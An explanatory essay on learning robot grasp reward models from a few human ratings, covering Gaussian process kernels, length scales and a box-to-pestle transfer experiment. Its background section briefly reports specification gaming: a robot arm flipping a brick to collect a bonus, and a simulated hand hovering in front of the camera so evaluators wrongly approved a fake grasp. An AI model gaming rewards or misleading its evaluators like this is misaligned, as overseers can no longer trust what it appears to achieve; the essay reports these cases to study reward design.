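# Whether reward models learned from few samples generalise to similar objects: the part played by features and kernels

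## Reward models, few samples and similar objects: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot, learns how to act by trial and error. After each attempt the agent receives a number, the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards behaviour that earns more. The reward function is the rule that assigns this number to an attempt, and the policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. For a robot hand picking up a cup, one attempt is one grasp, the policy sets the angles of the finger joints, and the reward function should give a high number to a firm, upright grasp and a low one to a grasp that drops or cracks the cup.

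An engineer can write a robot's reward function as a formula, or a program can estimate it from the judgements of people who watch the robot. The estimated function is called a reward model, and it predicts how good a behaviour or result is. The policy then trains on these predictions, so people don't have to judge every attempt.

A reward model for a robot often takes only a few numbers, called features, as input. For a five-fingered hand, these might be the forces at the five fingertips. If $\tau$ is the full record of a grasp and $\phi$ computes the features from it, the model takes $o=\phi(\tau)$ as input and returns a predicted reward $\hat R(o)$, which depends on the grasp only through those features.

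A reward model fitted to grasps of a cup might also work for a jar, since fingertip forces are not specific to one object. Daniel, Viering and colleagues tested this on a real robot in *Active Reward Learning* (2014) and reported that a reward learned for one object transferred to a similar one. A longer version, Daniel (2015), left to future work how learning is affected by the choice of kernel, the function that determines how similar two cases are considered to be.

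### Why people learn rewards instead of writing them

Writing a formula for a good grasp is harder than it looks. Researchers have proposed many measures of grasp stability, but Daniel and colleagues point out that these produce worse grasps than a robot learns when a person guides its arm by hand.

A small omission in a reward formula can do a lot of damage, because a learning agent will find whatever scores well. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one but flipped the red brick over instead. According to an author's comment on the LessWrong copy, the reward included a fixed bonus for grasping the red brick while its bottom face was more than 3 cm up, and flipping the brick was the easy way to collect it. A fuller formula would also have required the top face to be above the bottom face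 and the red brick to line up with the blue one, but it is easy to forget one of these conditions. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, add that a reward affects how quickly the agent learns as well as what it learns, so the designer must know the particular task well.

Judging a result is often easier than specifying it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that staff spent two hours writing a formula that made a simulated robot do a backflip. A person who only judged video clips needed less than an hour, and the resulting flip was more elegant. This evidence comes from one task, and the company was comparing its own method with its own formula.

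Human evaluators also make mistakes. In another of OpenAI's tests, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. Krakovna and colleagues also list poor generalisation as one reason a learned reward can be wrong, even when the human judgements were correct.

### Ratings, comparisons and demonstrations

A numerical rating scores a single grasp. Ratings show how good each grasp was and how much better it was than another, so a person can express a strong preference. But people do not rate consistently, so Daniel and colleagues treat each rating as the true value plus a random error, $R=f(o)+\eta$. They cite a review by the psychologist George Miller, who found that people convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits in one judgement of a one-dimensional stimulus. That is enough to distinguish roughly three to 15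 levels, however finely someone divides the scale.

A pairwise comparison asks which of two grasps is better. The usual way to turn the answers into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(\tau_2)-R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

Two grasps with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, while a reward gap of 2 gives the better grasp about an 88% chance. Fitting finds the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable. Because the formula uses only differences between rewards, comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the reward. This doesn't matter when the aim is to find the best grasp.

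Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer comparisons to ratings because comparisons are easier for people and more consistent. They also concede that each comparison gives at most one bit of information, so a model can easily attribute the reward to something irrelevant. Daniel and colleagues chose ratings to get more information from each question. That argument has some force when a person will answer only ten questions.

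A demonstration shows the learner a good way to do the task. Inverse reinforcement learning, the usual method for such data, looks for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be a good choice, but many reward functions usually fit. Someone who lifts a cup by its handle may care about the handle, about keeping the cup upright or about not burning their fingers. All three explanations fit the cup but could imply different ways to lift a bowl, so the ambiguity matters most when the object changes. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that learners struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. Some skills are hard to demonstrate at all, and Daniel and colleagues give the example of throwing a basketball with a robot arm.

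### How few is few

At the low end, the robot of Daniel and colleagues requested six, 12 and 27 ratings in three trials. *Data-efficient learning of object-centric grasp preferences* (Fleytoux, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses one to four labels per object, each marking a grasp as good or as one to avoid. With 80 labels in total, the system chose an acceptable grasp about 80% of the time on a public collection of 244 objects. The backflip took around 900 comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues) describes the method behind it and reports that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

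These counts are hard to compare. By Miller's figures, six ratings convey perhaps 10 to 23 bits, against at most 900 for the backflip. The number of features also matters, because a model that takes five fingertip forces as input has far less to learn than one that takes an image. Fleytoux and colleagues therefore compress each image patch from about 115,000 numbers to 32 before fitting anything to the labels.

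### Three meanings of "similar object"

For a reward model, two objects are similar only if their features are similar, whereas people call objects similar when they look alike or have the same use. The features of a new object can relate to those of the old one in three different ways. Suppose a person has rated a robot's grasps of a jam jar and the features are the fingertip forces.

A new object may produce values the model has already seen, as with a tin of beans about as heavy and as wide as the jar. The robot may need different joint angles to hold the tin, but a good grasp puts much the same forces on the fingers as a good grasp of the jar did, and a bad grasp resembles bad grasps the person has already rated. The model only has to repeat or interpolate between ratings it was fitted to. The policy still has to find the finger positions that produce the forces of a good grasp on the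 tin.

A new object may have the same features as the old one but need values outside the range that was rated. Suppose the new object is a full two-litre bottle of water. The same five forces describe the grasp, but a secure hold needs more force than any grasp of the jar used. The ratings contain no direct evidence about that range, so the prediction depends on assumptions built into the model, especially the choice of kernel. The model might continue the trend that more force is worse, which it learned because hard grips cracked the jar, or it might fall back to some default value.

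A listed feature may also hardly vary among the rated objects. If all the objects rated so far weighed about the same, a model can learn nothing about the effect of weight from their ratings. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this by having the robot identify which features the human input covered poorly and choose comparison questions that target them. In simulation, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few.

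A reward model can fail on a similar object because a feature is missing. Suppose the new object is a jam jar with wet paint on one side. It has the same weight and shape as the old jar, and grasping the painted side produces the same forces as grasping the clean side. The person would call the first grasp a failure and the second a success, but the model must give both the same reward, because if $\phi(\tau_1)=\phi(\tau_2)$ then $\hat R(\phi(\tau_1))=\hat R(\phi(\tau_2))$ for any function $\hat R$. More ratings would not help. Given equal numbers of ratings of +800 for the clean side and −800 for the painted side, a model that treats disagreement as noise will settle near zero for both. Nor would a different kernel on the same features help. The fix is to add a feature, such as one that combines where the fingers touch the jar with a map of the paint.

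Fleytoux and colleagues argue that an object's shape does not determine how a robot should hold it. Their examples include fresh paint and prescription glasses, whose lenses a gripper should not touch. A robot should usually grasp a knife by the handle, but may have to hold the blade when handing the knife to a person. A model without a feature for the task cannot distinguish these two cases, because the knife is the same in both.

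Their hammer is a more instructive example because the features determine which of the three meanings applies to it. Its shape suggests a grasp by the handle, but its uneven weight makes the head a better place to hold it. If the model's only input is shape, the distribution of weight is a missing feature. If the inputs include fingertip forces, these would probably reflect the distribution of weight, since a hammer held by the end of the handle twists in the grip. The hammer would then only produce new values of existing features. Whether the reward transfers to similar objects therefore has no answer until the features are specified.

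### Scoring grasps well and training a good policy

There are two ways to measure how well the reward model does when used on the new object, and experimenters often report only one.

Accuracy measures the model's scores directly. Someone collects grasps of the new object, establishes which are better, and counts how often the model ranks a pair correctly. Policy performance measures how well the model serves its purpose, which is to train a policy. A policy trains on the model's rewards, and then a person judges the resulting grasps or a known true reward scores them. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method. The reward model's own score for the finished policy is not evidence, as the example of the hand that hovered in front of the camera shows. *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a reward model for many kinds of robot task, accordingly lists generalisation to new tasks and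 usefulness for policy learning as separate aims.

A reward model that ranks more test pairs correctly can still train a worse policy. Suppose a person ranks four grasps of a new cup A, B, C, D, from best to worst. A model that swaps C and D gets five of the six pairs right, and a policy trained on it can still learn to use A. Another model gets all six right but gives its highest score to a fifth grasp, outside the test, that cracks the cup. A policy trained on this model will learn to crack cups if it ever tries that grasp. Because training searches for high scores, it tends to find attempts that the model scores too highly. For this reason *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026), a paper on training robot policies, calls for high precision, meaning that the attempts a model marks as successes should actually be successes.

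Even a reward model that ranks every output correctly can fail to produce a good policy. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove this for language models. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every output the current policy is likely to produce, the policy has almost no gradient to follow. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the scores across those outputs, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the lower bound tenfold. They also prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

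Razin and colleagues show that the same reward model can work well for one starting policy and badly for another. Their theorems do not cover robot hands, but the same thing could plausibly happen on a new object. A policy that starts from scratch on a smooth bottle may drop it every time. A reward model may rank these drops perfectly but score them so similarly that the policy has very little to learn from. Kaufmann and colleagues cite related experiments by McKinney and others, in which reward models that had developed alongside one policy could fail to train a fresh one. This matters because reusing a reward on a new object often means training a fresh policy.

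Accuracy is still useful. *RoboReward* (2026) compares 22 large pretrained models as judges of robot behaviour and finds that, in simulation and on real robots, better accuracy led to better policies. It also warns that even small reward errors can limit a policy's performance. Razin and colleagues prove that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy, but *RoboReward* suggests that it often does among the models people actually build.

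A poor policy on a new object is harder to interpret than a poor accuracy score, because the cause may be the reward model, the learning algorithm, or a hand that cannot hold the object. Experimenters need to know the true reward to separate these explanations, and they have it in simulation but almost never on a real robot. A good policy is also limited evidence for the reward model, since it covers only the grasps that the policy tried during training.

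## How a kernel carries ratings from one object to another

Suppose a robot grips a paper cup twice and a person rates each grip. At 2 newtons (N) the robot holds the cup firmly, and the person rates the grip +1. At 6 N the cup buckles, and the person rates the grip −1. The robot must now pick up a different paper cup, and its reward model has to predict the reward for a grip of 3 N or 12 N. The person rated neither force, so the prediction requires an assumption about how closely the reward at one force resembles the reward at another. In a Gaussian process, the kernel specifies that assumption.

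A kernel is a function $k(o,o')$ that takes two inputs and returns the covariance of their rewards. The covariance is large when the two rewards should rise and fall together, and near zero when knowing one would not help to predict the other. Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in the "Covariance Functions" chapter of their textbook on Gaussian processes, say that the kernel defines what counts as similar. A function is a valid kernel only if its table of values is positive semidefinite for any set of inputs. This condition rules out contradictions, such as A behaving exactly like B, and B exactly like C, while A behaves in exactly the opposite way to C.

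A Gaussian process treats the reward of every possible grip as an unknown quantity. *Regression*, an earlier chapter of the same book, defines the process as a collection of such quantities, any finite set of which has a joint Gaussian distribution, the many-variable version of the bell curve. Two functions, the kernel and the prior mean, specify the process completely. The prior mean is the reward the model predicts before it has any ratings, and users generally set it to zero.

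The most common kernel is the squared exponential,

$$k(o,o')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac{(o-o')^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how far rewards typically lie from the prior mean. The length scale $\ell$ sets how close two grips must be to count as similar. The covariance drops to 61% of its maximum for grips one length scale apart, to 14% at two and to 1% at three. *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, the longer account of the grasping study by Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, uses this kernel with a prior mean of zero.

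Given ratings $\mathbf{y}$ of $n$ grips, with noise variance $\sigma_n^2$, the predicted reward of a new grip $o_*$ and its variance are

$$\mu(o_*)=\mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y},$$

$$v(o_*)=k(o_*,o_*)-\mathbf{k}_*^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}_*$ lists the covariance between the new grip and each rated grip. The matrix $K$ holds the covariances among the rated grips, and its inverse corrects for overlap, so that ten ratings of nearly identical grips do not count as ten independent pieces of evidence. Adding $\sigma_n^2$ along the diagonal allows for error in the ratings. The prediction is a weighted sum of the old ratings, with weights that depend on similarity in feature space. Neither formula includes the object itself, so a rating of the first cup affects predictions for the second only because the forces are similar.

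In the variance formula, the first term is the uncertainty before any ratings, and the second is how much the ratings reduce it. The ratings $\mathbf{y}$ don't appear in the formula, so with the kernel fixed, the variance depends on which grips the person rated, not on whether the ratings agreed. Daniel and colleagues also add the noise variance, which makes the result the uncertainty about the next rating instead of about the reward.

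### The two ratings worked through

Take a signal variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and a length scale of 2 N. The covariance between the two rated grips is $\exp(-16/8)\approx 0.14$. A new grip of 3 N has a covariance of 0.88 with the 2 N grip and 0.32 with the 6 N grip. After the correction for overlap, the weights are 0.85 and 0.21, so the prediction is

$$\mu(3)=0.85\times(+1)+0.21\times(-1)=0.64,$$

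with a variance of about 0.19. That seems reasonable for a grip slightly firmer than one the person liked.

At 12 N the covariances are 0.000004 and 0.011. The prediction is −0.01 and the variance is almost 1, about the same as if the person had rated nothing. At 6 N the model predicts −0.99. A grip that would crush the cup therefore scores much better than the grip the person marked as bad, because the prediction at 12 N has returned to the prior mean of zero. The predicted reward is lowest at about 6.4 N, so a policy that starts at 8 N would raise its score by squeezing harder.

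The variance is 1 at 12 N and only 0.01 at 6 N, so it does indicate the problem. But in Daniel and colleagues' system, the policy trains on the predicted reward alone, and the variance only helps decide when the robot should ask for another rating. If someone reuses the finished reward model on a new object and nobody provides new ratings, the variance no longer protects against the problem.

A lower prior mean would help here. With a prior mean of −1, the model predicts about −1.0 at both 6 N and 12 N, and 0.69 at 3 N. However, it then predicts a low rating for every unfamiliar grip, including the strong grip that a full bottle needs. Duvenaud, in *The Kernel Cookbook*, an online guide to choosing kernels, recommends fitting a constant mean to the data, but these two ratings average to zero, so fitting would leave the mean unchanged.

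Other length scales give quite different predictions. With a length scale of 0.5 N, the prediction at 3 N drops to 0.13, because a grip only 1 N away already counts as a different case. With a length scale of 10 N, it is 0.45 at 3 N and −2.6 at 12 N. The weights at 12 N are −0.94 on the good rating and 1.69 on the bad one, and the negative weight continues the downward trend. The variance there is just 0.16, even though nobody has rated a grip near 12 N. The long length scale only delays the return to the prior mean. At 30 N the model predicts −0.42, again better than the −0.88 it gives the 6 N grip. Duvenaud's rule of thumb is that a squared exponential kernel generally cannot extrapolate more than one length scale from the data.

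### A separate length scale for each feature

Real grasps need more than one feature, and some features matter more than others. Automatic relevance determination gives each feature $d$ its own length scale:

$$k(o,o')=\sigma_f^2\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_d\frac{(o_d-o'_d)^2}{\ell_d^2}\right).$$

If the length scale $\ell_d$ is very large, even big differences in feature $d$ barely change the covariance. This effectively removes the feature from the model, as *Procedure*, part of the documentation for the statistical software package mogp-emulator, notes. A small $\ell_d$ makes the feature important. *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis of the posterior predictive* (2017) traces the method's name, automatic relevance determination, to work on neural networks in the 1990s. Daniel and colleagues use the method to estimate which of their features matter, although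 the formula they print appears to have a single length scale.

The method cannot learn the relevance of a feature that never varied in the rated examples. If all the rated cups weighed 0.1 kg, then $o_d-o'_d=0$ for every pair of rated grips, so the length scale for weight has no effect on $K$ and every value fits the ratings equally well. The software will return the value the prior favours or, if there is no prior, the value the search started from.

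Now let the new cup be full, so that it weighs 0.6 kg. The change in weight multiplies the covariance with each old grip by the same factor, $\exp(-0.5^2/2\ell_w^2)$, where $\ell_w$ is the length scale for weight. If $\ell_w$ is 5 kg, the factor is 0.995 and the model gives the 3 N grip a reward of 0.63 with a variance of 0.19, almost the same as before. This prediction is confident but probably wrong, because the cup would probably slip. If $\ell_w$ is 0.2 kg, the factor is 0.04, the prediction is 0.03 and the variance is back to 1, so the ratings of the light cup are almost useless. No rating in the data favours either length scale.

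Designers often prefer priors that switch features off. In *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Levine, Popović and Koltun fit a relevance kernel to demonstrations, with a weight $\Lambda_{dd}$ for each feature. A weight of zero corresponds to an infinite length scale. They add a penalty $\sum_d\log(\Lambda_{dd}+1)$ to keep most weights small, which makes sense when many of the features are irrelevant. But in a plain relevance kernel, the penalty would set the weight of a constant feature to zero, because that weight has no effect on how well the model fits the data. The model would then treat the feature as irrelevant even though nobody had tested it.

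### What different kernels assume

The squared exponential kernel assumes that reward changes smoothly and at the same pace everywhere. Other kernels make different assumptions, and the paper cup example is small enough to compare them on the same two ratings.

A linear kernel assumes a straight-line trend, and Duvenaud notes that a Gaussian process with this kernel is Bayesian linear regression. With $k(o,o')=1+(o-4)(o'-4)$ and forces in newtons, the predictions lie on a line that passes almost exactly through both ratings and never returns to a default. The model predicts −4 at 12 N, and +2 for a grip of 0 N, which would not lift the cup.

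Matérn kernels resemble the squared exponential but permit rougher functions. One of them is

$$k(r)=\left(1+\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{\sqrt3\,r}{\ell}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance between the two inputs. Rasmussen and Williams cite the statistician Michael Stein, who considers the extreme smoothness of the squared exponential unrealistic for many physical processes and recommends the Matérn family. A cup wall that gives way abruptly is a plausible example. Far from the data, however, this kernel returns to the prior mean too.

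A warped kernel first passes the input through a curve and then applies an ordinary kernel to the result. It is non-stationary, which means that the same difference in force can matter a lot in one range and hardly at all in another. Levine and colleagues use an S-shaped curve,

$$w(o)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-(o-m)/s)},$$

for rewards that are flat over wide regions and change quickly in between. With the centre $m$ at 4 N and the width $s$ at 0.5 N, the curve sends 6 N to 0.98 and 12 N to 1.00, so both grips land in nearly the same place. With a length scale of 0.5 on the warped axis, the model then predicts −1.00 at 12 N.

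| Kernel | 3 N | 6 N | 12 N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, length scale 0.5 N | 0.13 | −0.99 | 0.00 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 2 N | 0.64 | −0.99 | −0.01 |
| Squared exponential, length scale 10 N | 0.45 | −0.88 | −2.63 |
| Matérn, length scale 2 N | 0.59 | −0.99 | −0.04 |
| Linear | 0.50 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| Warped squared exponential | 0.88 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

The six models' predictions are all close to the rating at 6 N but differ widely from each other at 12 N. Replacing the squared exponential with a Matérn kernel of the same length scale has little effect here, much less than changing the length scale does. Comparing kernels at their default length scales can therefore be misleading.

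The warped kernel gives the most sensible predictions in the table, but its centre of 4 N was chosen rather than learned from the ratings. A centre of 3 N would fit the two ratings almost as well and would cut the prediction at 3 N from 0.88 to 0.17. Levine and colleagues find that the search can get stuck when they fit the centre to data, because the slope that should move the centre towards the right value falls to zero as the curve gets steeper.

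A kernel can also build in an invariance, which is a change to the input that should leave the reward the same. Consider a gripper with two identical fingers pressing with forces $a$ and $b$. Duvenaud's recipe for making the order of the inputs irrelevant is to add the kernel to a copy of itself with the inputs swapped:

$$k_{\text{sym}}\big((a,b),(a',b')\big)=k\big((a,b),(a',b')\big)+k\big((b,a),(a',b')\big).$$

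A rating of a grip with 2 N on the left finger and 4 N on the right now also applies in full to the mirror-image grip. This greatly reduces the number of ratings needed, which matters when there are only six. But if the new object is a mug with a handle on one side, the two grips may deserve different rewards, and this kernel can't assign them, however many ratings are collected.

### Changing the features or changing the kernel

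If $\phi$ computes features from a raw record $x$ of a grasp, then $k(\phi(x),\phi(x'))$ is itself a kernel on the raw records. For example, the warped kernel above can be described either as a new kernel on force or as the ordinary squared exponential kernel on a new feature, $w(\text{force})$, and the predictions are identical. Similarly, dividing each feature by its length scale and then using a length scale of 1 for all of them gives the same kernel as automatic relevance determination.

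Conversely, according to *Regression*, every positive definite kernel has an expansion in basis functions, possibly infinitely many. A Gaussian process with any such kernel is therefore linear regression on a suitable set of features, which is infinite for the squared exponential kernel.

No kernel can make up for a missing feature, as with the painted jar, but a flexible one can reduce the number of features a person has to design. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot playing a form of mini-golf with eight targets of different value. A linear reward would need several features, such as the distance from the ball to each target. A Gaussian process needs only the speed and angle of the shot, because it can learn a separate peak for each target.

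In practice, features and kernels differ most in where their information comes from. A computer can learn features from images that nobody has rated, as Fleytoux and colleagues did when they compressed each image patch to 32 numbers. A kernel's parameters normally come from the ratings. Duvenaud describes a kernel $k(Ax,Ax')$ in which the matrix $A$ projects the input onto a few directions, and relays Edward Snelson and Zoubin Ghahramani's argument for fitting $A$ together with the rest of the kernel. The usual alternative, principal component analysis, keeps the directions in which the inputs vary most, whether or not they affect the reward. Their argument is sound, but a projection from 32 numbers to two has 64 entries, which a handful of ratings cannot determine. With few ratings, the choice is therefore often between features learned without regard to the reward and a kernel with too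 many parameters to fit reliably.

### Fitting a length scale to six ratings

The standard way to choose length scales is to maximise the marginal likelihood, the probability that the model would have given to the observed ratings before seeing them. Its logarithm is

$$\log p(\mathbf{y})=-\frac12\mathbf{y}^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}-\frac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2I|-\frac n2\log 2\pi.$$

The first term of the log marginal likelihood measures how well the ratings fit the pattern that the kernel implies. The second penalises flexible models, which spread their probability over many possible sets of ratings. The third is constant. Rasmussen's lecture slides *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters* (2022) show a dataset that a very short length scale would fit almost perfectly, but the marginal likelihood is still higher for a longer one.

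This safeguard does not work with only the two ratings of the paper cup. The log marginal likelihood is −2.84 for a length scale of 0.5 N, −2.98 for 2 N and −12.46 for 10 N. It keeps rising as the length scale shrinks towards zero, where the model learns nothing about any grip except the two that the person rated. A length scale of 0.5 N makes the ratings only about 1.16 times as probable as 2 N does, yet the two settings predict 0.13 and 0.64 for the same 3 N grip. If the person gives a third rating of +1 at 3 N, the best length scale rises to about 1.75 N, so one noisy rating can determine whether the model generalises at all.

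Automatic relevance determination fits a separate length scale for each input, so the number of unknowns grows with the number of inputs. With five fingertip forces, it has seven parameters to fit: five length scales, the signal variance and the noise variance. One of the trials by Daniel and colleagues used six ratings in total. For comparison, *Regression* describes a model of a robot arm with a separate length scale for each of 21 inputs. That model worked very well, and it was fitted to a subset of 44,484 examples.

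When nearby ratings disagree, the underlying function may really change between them, or the ratings may be noisy. *Regression* illustrates this with artificial data that have a true length scale of 1 and a noise level of 0.1. With the length scale fixed at 0.3, the fitted noise almost vanished and the model fitted every bump as a real change in the function. With the length scale fixed at 3, the noise rose to 0.89 and the model attributed most of the variation to error. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true values on that dataset. With six ratings from an inconsistent person, it often will not be enough to distinguish a careless answer from a grip that really is worse.

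The fit can also fail because the kernel is wrong. The true reward may jump suddenly, as it does when a cup cracks. Duvenaud warns that when a squared exponential kernel is fitted to a function with such a jump, its length scale may become extremely short and the predictions may fall to zero almost everywhere. One sign of this is a length scale that keeps shrinking as more data arrive, but six ratings are too few to show that trend.

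Levine and colleagues met a more extreme version of the problem when learning from demonstrations. Their method estimates the rewards and the kernel together, and the likelihood can grow without limit as the feature weights and rewards all go to zero. They added a prior that rules out this solution and restarted the search from several random points to avoid poor local optima. A prior on each length scale is also sensible for a robot with few ratings. An engineer who knows that a paper cup responds much the same to 2 N and 2.2 N, but differently to 6 N, already knows more about the length scale than anyone could learn from two ratings.

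### Comparisons instead of ratings

A person who only says which of two grips is better supplies no numbers to put into $\mathbf{y}$. Bıyık and colleagues connect the answers to the unknown rewards with a probit likelihood,

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{R(A)-R(B)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. One way to read this formula is that the person judges each grip with an independent error of variance $\sigma^2$ and then picks the one that seems better. It plays the same part as the Bradley–Terry model and has a very similar shape.

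The formulas for the posterior mean and variance no longer apply, because they are exact when the observations have Gaussian noise, as the textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* explains, and a choice between two options is not a number with Gaussian noise. A common substitute is the Laplace approximation. It first finds the rewards $\hat{\mathbf{f}}$ at the compared grips that are most probable given the kernel and the answers. This search is fairly safe because the log likelihood for a probit model is concave and so has no separate local peaks, as Williams notes in *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*. The method then centres a Gaussian at these most probable rewards and matches its width to the curvature there. A sharp peak means that the answers determine the rewards well. The predicted reward for a new grip is $\mathbf{k}_*^\top K^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{f}}$, so the estimated rewards replace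 the ratings and the kernel does the same job as before.

Suppose the person says only that the 2 N grip was better than the 6 N grip. With a length scale of 2 N and $\sigma=1$, the most probable rewards are +0.32 at 2 N and −0.32 at 6 N, and the prediction at 3 N is 0.21. The exact average rewards, which can be calculated for a single comparison, are +0.36 and −0.36, so the approximation slightly underestimates the size of the rewards in this case. The problem at 12 N remains, because the model predicts a reward of almost zero there, which is higher than the −0.32 at 6 N.

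Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so Bıyık and colleagues choose an arbitrary reference point and alter the kernel to fix the reward there at zero. They argue that this introduces no assumption, because any reward function can be shifted to equal zero at that point without changing any preference.

The reference point doesn't change which preferences a model can represent, but with few comparisons it affects the model's predictions. Far from the data, the predicted reward returns to zero, which means "as good as the reference point". The model therefore rates an untried 12 N grip about as good as the best grip so far if the reference is the 2 N grip, but about as bad as the one that buckled the cup if the reference is the 6 N grip.

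## Robot grasping experiments with new objects

In the paper cup example, the robot could choose a grip force. A real robot hand sets joint angles, and the resulting forces depend on the object it is holding, so a new object always changes the policy's task. Daniel and colleagues replaced a box with a pestle to test whether the reward model could stay unchanged.

### Learning to grasp a box

The robot was a KUKA arm with a five-fingered hand from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. The policy set the hand's 15 finger joints. The robot had no camera image, no description of the object and no information about where its fingers touched it. The reward model used the squared exponential kernel, and its only features were the magnitudes of the five fingertip forces, which a program calculated from the joint torques.

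The object was a cardboard box measuring 7.5 × 5.5 × 2 cm, with two metal bars inside that together weighed 350 g. The weight made weak grasps fail, and with the bars inside, the hand could not get a hold by squashing the cardboard.

Each trial had ten rounds of 15 grasps and started with a random policy and no ratings. After each round, the program picked the grasp whose forces seemed most likely to beat the best one so far. It requested a rating only if the grasp was unrated and the model's uncertainty about it was more than three times the estimated error in the person's ratings. The robot then repeated the grasp, and the person scored it from −1000 to +1000. The program updated the model and looked for another grasp that needed a rating, stopping when none qualified. A repeated grasp may not produce exactly the same forces, so some of the error in the ratings probably came from the robot.

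A threshold of three saved the rater a lot of work, but it was a risky choice, because performance began to drop at a threshold of two in the group's own simulations of a reaching arm.

To measure progress, the experimenters labelled the grasps afterwards, but did not use these labels in training. A grasp scored −1 if the hand did not lift the box or if a slight push made it slip. A firm grasp scored 0 if the box had turned and 1 if the box kept its orientation.

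The robot learned a successful grasp in all three trials of 150 grasps, with six, 12 and 27 ratings. The trial with 27 ratings required more because the end joint of the thumb failed after about 80 grasps, and the hand could no longer produce the forces that had earned good ratings. The robot had to find another way to hold the box, and its attempts produced forces far from those of any rated grasp. This raised the model's uncertainty, so the program requested many more ratings. The robot still learned a good grasp with the faulty thumb.

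Daniel and colleagues also trained the robot with a reward formula they wrote themselves, which rewarded it for reaching a set total force across all five fingers. In two trials the robot ended up lifting the box reliably, and in another it lifted the box in ten of the last 15 grasps. But the box did not keep its orientation.

Daniel and colleagues conclude that a learned reward can outperform a hand-coded one, but the comparison is a little unfair to the hand-coded formula, which uses only the total force. Forces of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 N add up to 8 N, and so do forces of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1 N, so the formula must reward both grasps equally, even if one tips the box. The Gaussian process receives all five forces and can give the grasps different rewards. Some of its advantage may therefore come from the richer input and not from the human ratings. A formula with a separate target for each finger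 would be a fairer comparison, but someone would have to know the right targets. Daniel and colleagues call it challenging to encode orientation by hand using only forces, which seems right.

### From the box to the pestle

To test transfer, the experimenters loaded the reward model with the training data from the first box trial, which included six ratings. They then started a new trial with a wooden pestle, 18 cm long, with a radius of 1.5 cm at the thin end and 2.25 cm at the thick end. Over this trial, the robot learned to grasp the pestle reliably without any further ratings.

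When its thumb failed, the robot requested a burst of new ratings even though it was still holding the same box. It needed none for the pestle, which was a new object. The thumb failure was the bigger change for the reward model because it made the old forces impossible, and the model depends on forces. The pestle allowed much the same forces as the box.

The pestle trial could have tested this explanation directly. The program normally requests ratings when the forces are unfamiliar, but the experimenters switched these requests off and do not report how many there would have been. Almost no requests would have confirmed that the forces on the pestle stayed within the range rated for the box, while many would have meant that the robot succeeded even though much of the reward was guesswork.

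### Why force features made the two objects alike

The reward model has no input for the object, so it predicts the same reward for the same five forces on the box and on the pestle. This works if a given set of forces should get the same rating on both objects, even if some forces come up more often on one than on the other (covariate shift). The assumption is reasonable for holding an object firmly, and the pestle was probably an easy case. Daniel and colleagues do not give its weight, but a tapered wooden rod of that size has a volume of about 200 cm³ and would weigh roughly 140 g. With a simple two-sided grip and a friction coefficient of 0.5, holding the 350 g box takes about 3.4 N on each side, and holding a 140 g pestle takes about 1.4 N. A grip only just firm enough for the box would hold the pestle with force to spare, and a hand is unlikely to crush solid wood.

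Transfer in the opposite direction would probably have been harder, because a grip rated highly on a light pestle could easily drop a heavier box. Transfer may therefore succeed in only one direction, even though the kernel assigns the two objects the same similarity in both.

The model's assessment of orientation is less likely to carry over to new objects than its assessment of firmness. None of the five features measures orientation, so the model can only have learned it indirectly, from a pattern of forces that accompanied a level box. That pattern depends on the box's flat sides and on where its weight lies. On a round, tapered pestle, the same five forces could come from a level grasp or a tilted one. Daniel and colleagues describe the pestle grasp as robust, which could mean either a 0 or a 1 on their scale.

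The force magnitudes also leave out where each finger touches the object, in which direction it pushes, and how fragile the object is. Because the metal bars kept the box from collapsing, no rating could reflect the damage that a hard grip does to something hollow. The model would give a high reward to the grip that suited the box even if the next object were a small carton of eggs, and further ratings of the box would not correct this error.

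### How much one pestle can show

One successful trial is weak evidence. If the method worked for only one new object in 20, it would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on the first try. The 150 grasps within the trial add little evidence, because they all come from one learning run and rest on the same six ratings. Six other ratings of the box might have produced a worse reward model.

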